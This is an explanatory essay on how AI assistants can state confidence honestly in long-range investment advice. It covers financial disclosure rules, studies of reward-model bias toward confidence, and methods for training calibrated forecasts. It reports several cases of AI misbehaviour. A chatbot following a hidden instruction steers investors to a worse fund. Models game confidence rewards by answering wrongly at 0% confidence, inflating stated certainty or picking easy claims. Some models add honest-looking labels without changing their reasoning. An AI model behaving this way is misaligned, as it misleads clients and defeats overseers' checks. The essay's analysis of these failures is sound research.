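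An assistant could copy nearly all of this. The quarterly figures are the least obvious part and perhaps the most useful. Suppose 50 out of every 100 investments turn out well, and an adviser recommends 90 of the 100. Even if it recommends all 50 good ones, its other 40 recommendations will be bad, so its "buy" raises the chance of a good result from 50% to at most about 56%. A client can't tell from a single answer how often an assistant recommends investing, but its developer could publish that figure.

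The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, has a similar rule in Standard V of its code of conduct. Members must have a reasonable basis for their recommendations, keep records that support them, tell clients about significant risks and limitations, and distinguish fact from opinion. The institute's handbook gives the example of a mining analyst who calculates from drilling samples that a company has more than 500,000 ounces of gold, then recommends the shares "based on the fact" that the gold is there. He breaks the standard by presenting his calculation as fact, because even a careful calculation of this kind is an opinion.

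The same applies to the 63% fall in battery costs in the endowment's answer. Only the past costs behind that figure are facts. The figure itself comes from a formula, which can make it look like a measurement. An assistant can follow the standard by introducing such a figure with "I calculate".

Dividing claims into fact and opinion is coarser than dividing them into trend, consensus and speculation, because a ten-year cost extrapolation and a hunch about early investors would both count as opinion. The EU rule partly makes up for this by requiring disclosure of sources and assumptions, which would show that the extrapolation is based on a data series and that the hunch has no such support.

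### Projecting returns

American brokers face a stricter rule. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under FINRA's Rule 2210, brokers may not predict or project performance in their communications, make exaggerated forecasts, or suggest that past performance will recur. A broker who sent clients the battery reply's claim that early investors will "earn strong returns" would almost certainly break the rule.

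According to the National Law Review, the ban exists because projections can be especially misleading and overly persuasive, particularly for retail investors. PIABA, a bar association that commented on the rule, argues that investors often rely more on projections than on other information, even though projections are very uncertain.

The rule text that FINRA (2026) filed with the SEC lists three existing exceptions. Brokers may illustrate mathematical principles, provide certain investment analysis tools, and publish price targets in research reports. A price target must have a reasonable basis, and the report must disclose how the analyst valued the shares and what could stop them from reaching the target.

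Once a firm has rated a share for a year, FINRA's separate rule on research reports requires its reports to include a chart of the share price showing when the rating or target changed. Readers can then compare the old targets with what happened. An assistant could allow the same comparison by giving the endowment a dated list of its forecasts to keep.

The rule on analysis tools also suits language models. A firm that offers a tool for simulating investment outcomes must tell users that the results may vary with each use and over time. An assistant could go further and report how much its answers vary: "I worked through this question 20 times, and my estimates ranged from 35% to 46%."

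In October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth exception, which will let brokers give projections and target returns for investments and strategies. FINRA lists the effective date as 1 February 2027, and the older ban applies until then. To use the exception, a firm will need written policies to ensure that a projection is relevant to the likely finances and goals of its audience. The firm must also explain the projection's assumptions, risks and limitations, and record where it came from.

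FINRA originally proposed an explicit requirement that the assumptions have a reasonable basis, but dropped it, arguing that its general standards already rule out projections without such a basis. It also dropped proposed requirements to disclose whether the projected return is net of fees and why the result might differ from the projection. Firms may still have to disclose both where leaving them out would be misleading.

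An assistant should always give projected returns both before and after fees. Suppose a storage fund projects 8% a year before fees and charges 2% a year. Over ten years, $100 grows to about $216 at 8% but only $179 at 6%, so the fee reduces the gain by nearly a third. A trustee who sees only the 8% would expect the $216.

The state regulators' association asked FINRA to allow projections for retail investors only alongside a recommendation, and only for those with the expertise to understand the limitations, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance*. The final text contains neither condition. However, Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, reports that FINRA expects firms to send projections only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them,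 which generally rules out mass advertising.

FINRA adapted the exception from the SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers, and the conditions in the two rules are nearly identical. The SEC's rule covers "hypothetical performance", meaning results that no actual portfolio achieved, such as projected returns or the returns from testing a strategy on old data. Almazora notes that in 2024 the SEC fined five firms for advertising hypothetical performance without the required policies on who should see it.

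Under the marketing rule, the same projection can be acceptable for one reader and misleading for another. An endowment's investment committee can probably judge a ten-year target return, while a student with some savings may not know which assumptions to question. An assistant often can't tell which of them it is talking to, so it could ask, or explain the assumptions in terms the student would understand.

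The marketing rule's special conditions don't apply when an adviser gives hypothetical performance in response to a client's unsolicited request. The endowment's question is much like one, so even a human adviser might not have to meet them when answering it. Laws against fraud would still apply.

### Meaningful cautions

Investors may sue a company when its published forecast turns out wrong. The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a public company that identifies a statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements". These must name important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast. Congress wanted companies to share their expectations without fearing a lawsuit whenever a forecast was wrong.

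Courts have had to decide what makes a caution "meaningful". In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), an appeals court accepted that a company needn't predict the exact problem that later arises. But it let the case continue because Baxter might have left out the main risks it faced when it made the forecast. In a 2015 case about the electronics company Harman, another court found that a caution isn't meaningful if it describes a problem as merely possible when it has already appeared.

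"All investments carry risk" would fail this test. The assistant could write instead:

> This fund could lose money if new batteries narrow the gap between midday and evening power prices. I expect the gap to narrow, so I don't consider this a remote risk.

The second sentence keeps an expected problem from sounding like an unlikely one.

The law protects forecasts, but in a 2017 case about the software company Quality Systems, an appeals court held that this protection does not cover a claim about the present made in the same statement. The first sentence of the battery reply mixes the two.

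Many courts read the law as protecting a forecast that carries adequate cautions, even if the company's managers knew the forecast was false. An assistant should adopt the courts' standard for a good caution, but it should not give a client a forecast it doesn't believe, even with adequate cautions.

### Testing disclosure on investors

All these rules assume that people use what advisers disclose. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested this assumption with a disclosed conflict of interest. In their experiment at the University of Bayreuth, 2,300 of the 3,700 participants chose between two index funds, and the rest played banks or advisers.

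Investors first decided how much of 100 tokens to invest in each of six periods. One fund then charged 2 tokens per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 tokens and 3%. Both tracked the same invented index, so only the fees mattered. For someone investing 45 tokens a period, the first fund was better because

(45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1, compared with (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8.

For someone investing all 100 tokens, the second fund was better, at 91.2 to 89.2. Below about 67 tokens, the first was better. The index's performance didn't affect which fund paid more, so the researchers could mark every choice right or wrong without waiting for market results.

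Among investors who received no advice, 64% chose the better fund. Others first talked to an adviser, either a chatbot or a human. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser one of the funds to promote. The chatbot, GPT-5 mini, followed a hidden instruction, while human advisers earned a bonus if the investor chose the assigned fund. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund.

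| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Member of the public, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |
| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 82% | 38% |

A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, and disclosing the bank's interest made almost no difference. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so the bad advice didn't come from a mistake about the fees.

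Good judgment only partly protected investors from bad advice. Among people who invested at least 67 tokens, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

The evidence against disclosure is weaker than the table suggests. Greubel and colleagues told investors that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which fund would trigger it or how large it was, so investors who wanted to allow for the bias didn't know which way to adjust. The bank label may also have made the chatbot seem more trustworthy, offsetting some of the suspicion the disclosure caused.

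When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, disclosure raised correct choices by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.0. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of nearly 9, so disclosure might have undone up to a third of the harm from the promotion.

The stakes were also tiny. On average, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 45 tokens about 4 pence and someone who invested 100 about 6 pence. Real investors might check advice more carefully when they have more to lose.

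More explicit disclosure may not solve the problem. Greubel and colleagues cite research by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often, and explicit sponsorship labels did not significantly reduce the effect.

Telling a client what a claim is based on gives the client something to check, which disclosing a conflict of interest does not. But the Bayreuth investors could see both funds' fees, and many still never worked out what those fees meant. An assistant that gives the endowment a list of assumptions should therefore also show how each assumption affects the decision.

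Greubel and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on the client. A firm would compare the available products and block a recommendation if another product offered the same benefits and never paid less, unless the client had a documented reason to prefer the first. The check would block a storage fund that charges more than an otherwise identical one. It couldn't determine whether the endowment should choose storage or a stock index, because either could do better.

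### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosure can also change what the adviser says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure, and some of them earned more when the estimate was too high.

When these advisers had to disclose how they were paid, their suggestions rose by about $4. Clients discounted the advice more, but by less than $3, so the clients' estimates were more than $1 higher than without disclosure. The researchers suggest that an adviser who has warned the client may feel entitled to exaggerate, or may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

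Clients may also find a warning hard to act on. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. A trustee is less likely to worry about offending a chatbot than about offending a human adviser.

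Later experiments found that disclosure does not always cause these harms. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found neither harm nor benefit from disclosure. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when investors could penalise their advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid one, and their advice improved.

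These replies are persuasive because in most of them the adviser has a reason to behave better. Disclosure seems to work better when it changes the adviser's conduct than when the client has to correct for a bias of unknown size. An AI developer that had to disclose payments from fund managers might refuse them. An assistant that must write "I found no survey of investors" when it has none may be more likely to search for one. None of these experiments tested that, however.

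The Bayreuth chatbot was very unlikely to show the effect that Cain and colleagues found, because its instructions were to promote the assigned fund whether or not the investor knew about the bank's bonus. A model trained on human approval might learn to exaggerate after a disclaimer if raters were more forgiving of bold claims that came with one.

### Who the rules cover

Many young investors overestimate their legal protection when they use AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from official schemes if AI advice went wrong. It also reports that 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI alone.

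Almost three-quarters of these people knew that AI can give wrong information. An assistant that warns only about mistakes therefore fails to tell them that they may have nowhere to complain, which many of them don't know.

In the UK, the FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but a tool set up to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. An investor who relies on a statement about a storage fund could therefore have legal protection if it came from one assistant but not if it came from another. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the FCA's Mills Review recommends considering whether the current regulatory boundaries still make sense as AI intermediaries develop.

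EU law depends more on what the chatbot does. According to Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot that uses an investor's circumstances to recommend a particular fund would generally be giving investment advice under the EU directive MiFID II. A firm giving such advice must act in the client's best interests, manage conflicts of interest and check that the advice suits the client, whether or not it uses AI. It is less clear when the developer of a general-purpose chatbot counts as such a firm. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not to tell them whose interests it serves.

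In the United States, the rules depend on the firm's role and legal status. Registered investment advisers must put their clients' interests first, and brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. The brokers' duty protects only individuals, so it wouldn't cover the endowment.

A developer of general-purpose AI might claim to be a publisher. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter that gave every reader the same advice did not have to register as an adviser. That exception is poorly suited to a chatbot that discusses one endowment's cash needs and goals.

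The table shows how the disclosure rules would probably apply if a general-purpose chatbot answered the endowment privately.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Does it cover the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on recommendations | People who recommend traded securities to the public | No, because the answer and the fund are both private |
| CFA Institute Standard V | The institute's members and candidates | Only if one of them passes it on as advice |
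| FINRA Rule 2210 | American brokerage firms | Only if a broker provides it or passes it on |
| SEC marketing rule | Registered advisers who advertise | No |
| US protection for forecasts | Public companies and people acting for them | No, and it also excludes funds set up as partnerships |

A human adviser who passes on a chatbot's answer is still responsible for it. The CFA Institute expects members to make reasonable efforts to check that other people's research is sound. Almazora reports that FINRA generally won't expect brokers to verify every assumption in someone else's projection, but that they must evaluate the source and whether the available information supports the projection. A broker would have little to evaluate if a chatbot's projection were only "12% a year".

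### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and these apply whether or not a financial regulator is involved. OpenAI reorganised its rules, called the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the rules now follow five values, including honesty and transparency. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

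Editions from 2025 were more specific about uncertainty. They ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works for questions such as last year's battery price, but it gives little help with an estimated 40% chance of success, which no single outcome can prove right or wrong.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, addresses the endowment's needs more directly. It says Claude should be open about how confident it is and how it reached its conclusions, and should not be deliberately vague. Claude should also consider what an exemplary professional would do in its position. Examples include doing careful work even if nobody will check it, giving honest opinions rather than telling people what they want to hear, and knowing the limits of one's expertise.

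These standards cover more than the professional rules do. They apply to private answers about private funds, and they address sycophancy, which a recommendation could contain while still meeting every labelling rule. But they are harder for an outsider to check. A regulator can see whether an analyst labelled, sourced and dated a forecast, but nobody can directly see whether "I'm fairly confident" is justified by the evidence available to a model.

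Enforcement is also weaker for AI advisers. The SEC can fine an adviser who breaks the marketing rule, whereas an AI developer writes its own standards and can change them. A client who lost money by relying on an AI's overconfident answer would probably need some other legal claim to recover it.

A company that builds an investment assistant on one of these models doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. It can keep the developer's broad demand for honesty and add the specific duties in a standing instruction:

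An adviser should separate measurements from forecasts. For each forecast that affects the recommendation, the adviser should name the source, the date and the main assumption, and explain how the advice would change if that assumption were wrong. The adviser should also give returns after fees, disclose any payment that depends on the client's choice, name the product that triggers it, and tell clients if they have no regulatory protection.

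Someone other than the client can check most of this by reading the answer. The last two items also depend on information the model may not have, so the company would need to supply details of its payments and legal status.

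## Training a model to answer this way

A standing instruction has to overcome habits the model learned in training, including leaving out doubt. Developers can largely correct that habit for questions with known answers. Ten-year judgments are harder because the usual training methods require outcomes that aren't known yet.

### Why preference training favours confidence

Reward models, which learn to predict raters' preferences, can teach an assistant to drop hedges in the same way as they teach it to agree with the user. Raters do seem to dislike hedges, but only slightly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the human comparisons behind a public reward model and found hedging phrases in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm sure" were also a little more common in rejected texts, so the raters were avoiding doubt more than seeking certainty.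 The reward model that learned from these comparisons had a much stronger preference. It gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. (The test scored openings without the answers that would follow, so it probably exaggerates how much a hedge matters in a full reply.)

Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them. All five preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. When the right answer began with a hedge, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models also favoured responses with a high confidence score attached, whether or not people had preferred those responses.

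The five models also differed in how they scored length. The oldest gave long answers higher scores, which encourages an assistant to sound complete. Several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. An assistant trained on those could learn to leave out the cost range and the main assumption.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging by finding and removing the pattern of internal activity that represents it. The same technique did not work well on sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that removing one bias can push training towards another, because several biases occur together in the data.

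*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay, faults the whole approach of training on raters' judgments because it rewards answers for seeming reliable. This criticism is too sweeping for questions whose answers raters can look up, but it applies well to ten-year forecasts.

### A reward for honest confidence

Developers can avoid relying on raters' tastes by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But "I don't know" also earns 0, so a confident guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

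Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence, *q*, with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the first part averages *p*. The Brier score averages (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), as shown earlier. Subtracting gives an expected reward of

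*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

If *p* is 0.7, a model that states 0.7 scores 0.49 on average. Stating 1.0 scores 0.49 − 0.09, or 0.40, and stating 0.5 scores 0.45, so the model does best by stating its honest confidence. The *p*² term also rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right, since an answer with an 80% chance of being right can score 0.64 on average.

Without the point for correctness, the model could do well by being wrong on purpose. Under the Brier score alone, an honest answer with 70% confidence loses 0.21 on average, while a nonsense answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that it can arise on practical datasets. The same problem can occur even with the point for correctness if the Brier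 penalty counts double. An honest answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model would do better to answer its hardest questions with nonsense at 0% confidence.

The training penalty must also square the gap between the model's confidence and whether it was correct. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the plain difference, but a model with a 70% chance of being right would then lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% and only 0.30 by claiming 100%.

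Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of those paragraphs. The table compares the trained model with the untrained model and one they rewarded only for correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on those |
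|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the second row was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would score by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. Asking it to reason about its uncertainty first, without retraining, lowered the calibration error only to 0.34.

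The drop to 0.03 is impressive, but a model could get close to zero by answering "62%" every time. That model's Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the one trained on correctness alone. So it improved mostly by learning how often it was right overall, and less by learning to tell its good answers from its bad ones, which matters more for the endowment.

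Calibration was also much worse on unfamiliar subjects. The trained model could still give high confidence to contradictory answers. An assistant with this fault might put 60% on the storage fund in one conversation and 60% on the stock index in the next.

### Training the wording

A model's internal confidence can be well calibrated even if its answers never express it. DeVilling gives the example of a model that is right on 70% of its answers and reports 70% confidence internally, but writes "The answer is X" every time.

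In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to express confidence by scoring a reader's forecasts. They took trivia questions with known answers and had the model, Llama 2 7B, write a paragraph on each topic. To teach it to express doubt at all, they first sampled many paragraphs, had another model merge them into one that stated each claim more confidently the more often it appeared, and trained Llama on the results. They then trained it further with a simulated reader, who used Llama's paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer, so it was −0.36 if the reader gave that answer 70% and −2.30 if the reader gave it 10%.

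Readers of the resulting paragraphs, both human and simulated, made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from a model trained only for accuracy, and they were right at least as often. The benefit carried over to science questions and biographies. But the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, which trustees would not do. Calculating the training reward also requires knowing the true answer.

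Other researchers compare a model's wording with its own confidence, which doesn't require a true answer. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) estimates that confidence by asking the same question another 20 times. If 12 of the 20 new answers support a claim, the model's confidence in it is 0.6. A language model then rates how decisive the original wording was, from 0 to 1, and the closer the two figures are, the more faithful the wording. Instructing the model to reflect on its confidence and express it improved faithfulness by up to 61%, without any training. Methods that calibrate confidence against accuracy sometimes made faithfulness worse.

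In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 trivia questions to train a model to report its confidence faithfully. The model wrote several answers to each question, with a confidence score for every sentence, and received a higher reward when the scores matched its confidence as measured by repeated sampling. The reward also counted correct answers, calibration against the truth and proper formatting. In a new step, the model predicted how well its scores would match its measured confidence. An accurate prediction could as much as double the weight of an answer that was already more faithful than average. Another model then turned the scores into ordinary phrases.

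| Model | Training | Faithfulness (1 is perfect) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| | Without self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| | With self-assessment | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| | Without self-assessment | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| | With self-assessment | 0.83 | 0.19 |

Both models became more faithful than GPT-5, which scored 0.61 even with MetaFaith's instructions. But adding self-assessment worsened Llama's Brier score, so although its wording matched its confidence more closely, that confidence was less accurate.

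That difference matters for long-range advice. Suppose the endowment's assistant answers 20 more times and writes each time that early investors earn the best returns, because business writers so often claim this. Its measured confidence is then 100%, so the faithful wording is "will earn strong returns", as in the original battery reply. Training for faithful wording would not correct that sentence.

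Developers can also fix the wording after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's confidence using questions with known answers, looks up hedges that readers associate with the adjusted level, and has a language model rewrite the answer. This improved calibration by up to 58% without retraining the original model. The method still needs known answers to questions similar to the ones clients will ask.

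### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasting questions provide known answers once they resolve. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the only reward. This is safe for yes-or-no questions because the model chooses only the probability of an event specified in the question, so it can't gain by picking a wrong answer.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B this way. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it beat a model with seven times as many parameters.

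*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model to search for evidence. The model forecast 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, most of them on several dates, and could read only news published by each date. On 230 later events, training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are high because they add up the errors on every possible outcome. Giving all outcomes equal probability scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the untrained model. The gains came both from finding better evidence and from turning evidence into better probabilities.

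The training algorithm can teach a model to misstate probabilities even when the reward is good. A common algorithm has the model answer each question several times, then subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Ye and colleagues showed that the division can change which probability the training favours. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model's rewards vary twice as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread halves the relative weight of the cases where the event happens, so the model learns to state 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or about 54%. Leaving out the division solves the problem.

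Training repeatedly on the same resolved events can also distort a model's forecasts, because the model can score best by memorising the outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough passes, and suggests remedies such as stopping training early. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, add that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises what happened.

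A trained model's forecasting score can depend heavily on which test cases are included. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on past returns of large American stocks, over horizons from one trading day to 126, about six months. The larger model's score rose from 27.4 to 54.7 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. But the researchers had kept only test cases in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened, and a real investor can't select cases that way. On all 412 candidate cases from the latest period, the larger model scored 35.2, compared with 28.3 for a simple rule based on recent price momentum and 25.9 for the smaller trained model.

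Their reward also penalises an honest "no view", because a forecast of zero earns nothing, the same as a forecast in the wrong direction. A forecast in the right direction earns more the closer it is to the actual change. If a stock is equally likely to rise or fall by 5%, a forecast of zero scores 0 and a forecast of +5% scores 50 on average. An assistant trained this way could learn to give the endowment a bold figure when it has no idea. Bolder forecasts don't explain all of the improvement, though. Multiplying the smaller model's original forecasts by the best constant raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6, while training raised it to 47.0.

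### From months to years

None of these studies shows that training on events a few months away improves forecasts of events ten years away. Some skills may carry over, such as checking how often similar things have happened. But training on short-range questions will often reward a model for expecting no change, and that habit could harm its long-range forecasts. A 5% yearly risk is only about 0.4% in any one month, but it reaches 40% over ten years.

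Hindcasts avoid the wait for outcomes, but as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, they rely on events from after the model's training data ends. Those events are recent for a current model, but a model with a much older cutoff could answer questions that span more years. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model built only from historical text and mentions others with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. A developer could ask a model with a 2005 cutoff about battery costs in 2015 and score the answer the same day.

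Such training would need careful checks, because text from after the cutoff easily slips into the training data. One model with a supposed cutoff of 1930 showed knowledge of the presidency in 1936. The period from 2000 to 2024 also contains only two non-overlapping decades, so thousands of ten-year questions would share the same financial crisis and long stretch of low interest rates. A model could learn patterns specific to those decades and apply them as if they were general rules.

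A developer could soon run a more modest test by training one copy of a model on questions that resolve within six months, leaving another copy without that training, and comparing their forecasts on questions that take three years to resolve. If the trained copy does no better on the three-year questions, there is little reason to expect it to do better on ten-year questions.

### Teaching a model to name the basis

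An assistant can learn whether its claims about the storage fund rest on a trend, a consensus or speculation, because that question has a right answer today, even though the assistant can't find out whether the fund will succeed. There appears to be no published test of training a model to label the basis of its claims, so the methods below are proposals that combine techniques researchers have used for other purposes.

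Developers could start by having annotators split each answer into separate claims, mark the basis of each claim, and note whether the recommendation would change if the claim were false. The annotators would need a rule for mixed cases. For example, BloombergNEF's analysts may have extended a trend to get their forecast, but an assistant that only quotes the forecast is reporting a view. Its sentence should therefore be labeled "consensus".

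This work would be slow and noisy. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked people for an easier judgment, how confident a sentence sounds. They kept 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings after removing those too far from the typical rating for each confidence level. Fine-tuning a small model on such data still improved how well its hedges matched its accuracy.

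Source tracing could supply many more examples. If the assistant does its research with tools, a log records each data series it opened, each calculation it ran and each survey it read. A program can then check the assistant's labels against the log. The label "trend" requires a named series and a calculation whose result matches the figure in the answer. The label "consensus" requires a document that identifies the group and the date. A claim with neither is labeled "speculation", or the model admits that it is recalling something it can't source. However, the log shows only what the assistant opened, which may not be what shaped its conclusion.

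Another language model can grade each reply using a rubric, a fixed list of questions about qualities a program can't easily check, such as whether the reply names the assumption that matters most and explains what would change the advice. Since reward models tend to give hedged text lower scores, the developer should first give the grader hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer and see whether the hedge alone changes the score.

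The reward for labels can follow the earlier formula. The assistant would label the basis for its judgment and state its confidence in that label. It would earn one point if the label was correct, minus the Brier score for its stated confidence. If the labels were checked against logs, the assistant could practise on ten-year questions without anyone waiting ten years. This would teach it to describe its evidence accurately, but wouldn't improve its forecasts.

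### Ways to game the reward

Training reinforces whatever earns points, including behaviour that nobody wanted. If a rubric gives a point for acknowledging uncertainty, a model can earn it most easily by putting "may" in every sentence. A reward based on stated probabilities discourages this. For a claim with a 90% chance of being true, saying 50% earns 0.65 on average and saying 90% earns 0.81. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model trained on forecasts with free-form answers. With the Brier score alone, the model gained little reward by guessing on hard questions. Adding a reward for correctness cut "Unknown" to about 4% of answers, and the model gave low-confidence guesses instead.

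An assistant can game the basis labels in the same way. If 60% of the claims in the training data are speculation, an assistant that labels every claim as speculation will be right 60% of the time. Scoring the three types of claim separately and averaging the results would lower its score to 33%.

Developers usually combine several rewards, and an ordinary preference reward can bring the overconfidence back. Suppose raters' tastes add a bonus of *b* × *q* for stating confidence *q*. The expected reward becomes

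*p*² − (*q* − *p*)² + *bq*,

which is highest when *q* is *p* + *b*/2. With a bonus of 0.2, an assistant that should say 70% learns to say 80%. A small taste for certainty is enough to spoil the calibration, so the developer has to measure calibration again after the last stage of training.

An assistant that chooses its own claims can raise its reward by choosing easy ones. "Grid batteries will still be in use in 2036" has perhaps a 99% chance of being true and earns 0.98. "This fund will not beat a stock index" has about a 60% chance on the earlier estimate and earns 0.36, although it is the claim the trustees need. Band and colleagues saw signs of this in their trained models, which made more claims that were correct but less precise. In a sample biography of a racing-car designer, the model used "I am certain" to introduce the vague claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1. Fixing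 the questions in advance prevents this. For the endowment, the reward could depend on how well a reader of the answer can forecast next year's battery costs and the gap between midday and evening prices.

The hardest problem to detect is an assistant that learns to add the right labels and reasons as before. It might call the early-investor claim a guess and still recommend 15% on the strength of it. Developers can look for this with pairs of cases that differ in one respect:

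| Change to the case | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Remove the battery cost series | The cost claim loses its "trend" label and its calculated range |
| Replace the series with one that shows no decline | The label stays and the forecast changes |
| Add evidence that late investors do just as well | The case for investing now gets weaker |

If the labels change but the recommendation never does, the labels have no bearing on the advice. The developer could reward the model for handling both cases in a pair correctly, but should keep some kinds of pairs out of training. A model can learn to pass a familiar test without changing how it reasons elsewhere.

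## Checking the answers without waiting for outcomes

The endowment can't score a ten-year forecast for ten years, but it can find some faults today by asking more questions. Suppose an assistant gives the storage fund a 40% chance of beating a stock index and, in another conversation, a 75% chance of failing to beat it. Those chances add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong, whatever happens by 2036. Other tests compare the answer with economic theory, past events, the client's circumstances or other judges' answers. These tests can expose a bad answer but can't prove that an answer is right.

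### Does the advice depend on the client?

An adviser can mention a client's age, debts and plans in every answer and still base the recommendation on one line of a questionnaire. A single answer wouldn't reveal this, so Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, compared thousands. They invented 1,000 clients with different ages, incomes, savings, debts, investment timelines and attitudes to risk. They chose values that covered realistic ranges but were almost unrelated, so older clients, for example, were no richer on average than younger ones. Four OpenAI models divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

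For each model, the researchers fitted a surrogate, a simple statistical model that predicts the AI's allocations from the client's details. The surrogate shows how much each detail matters to the prediction. If detail *j* has a share *s*ⱼ of the total importance, the feature concentration is

FC = Σ *s*ⱼ².

The concentration score would be 0.1 if ten details were equally important and 1 if a single detail decided everything. For GPT-4o's allocations to shares, the score was 0.78, and the client's self-reported risk tolerance had 88% of the importance. The surrogate accounted for about 88% of the variation in those allocations, so it was a fair description of what GPT-4o did.

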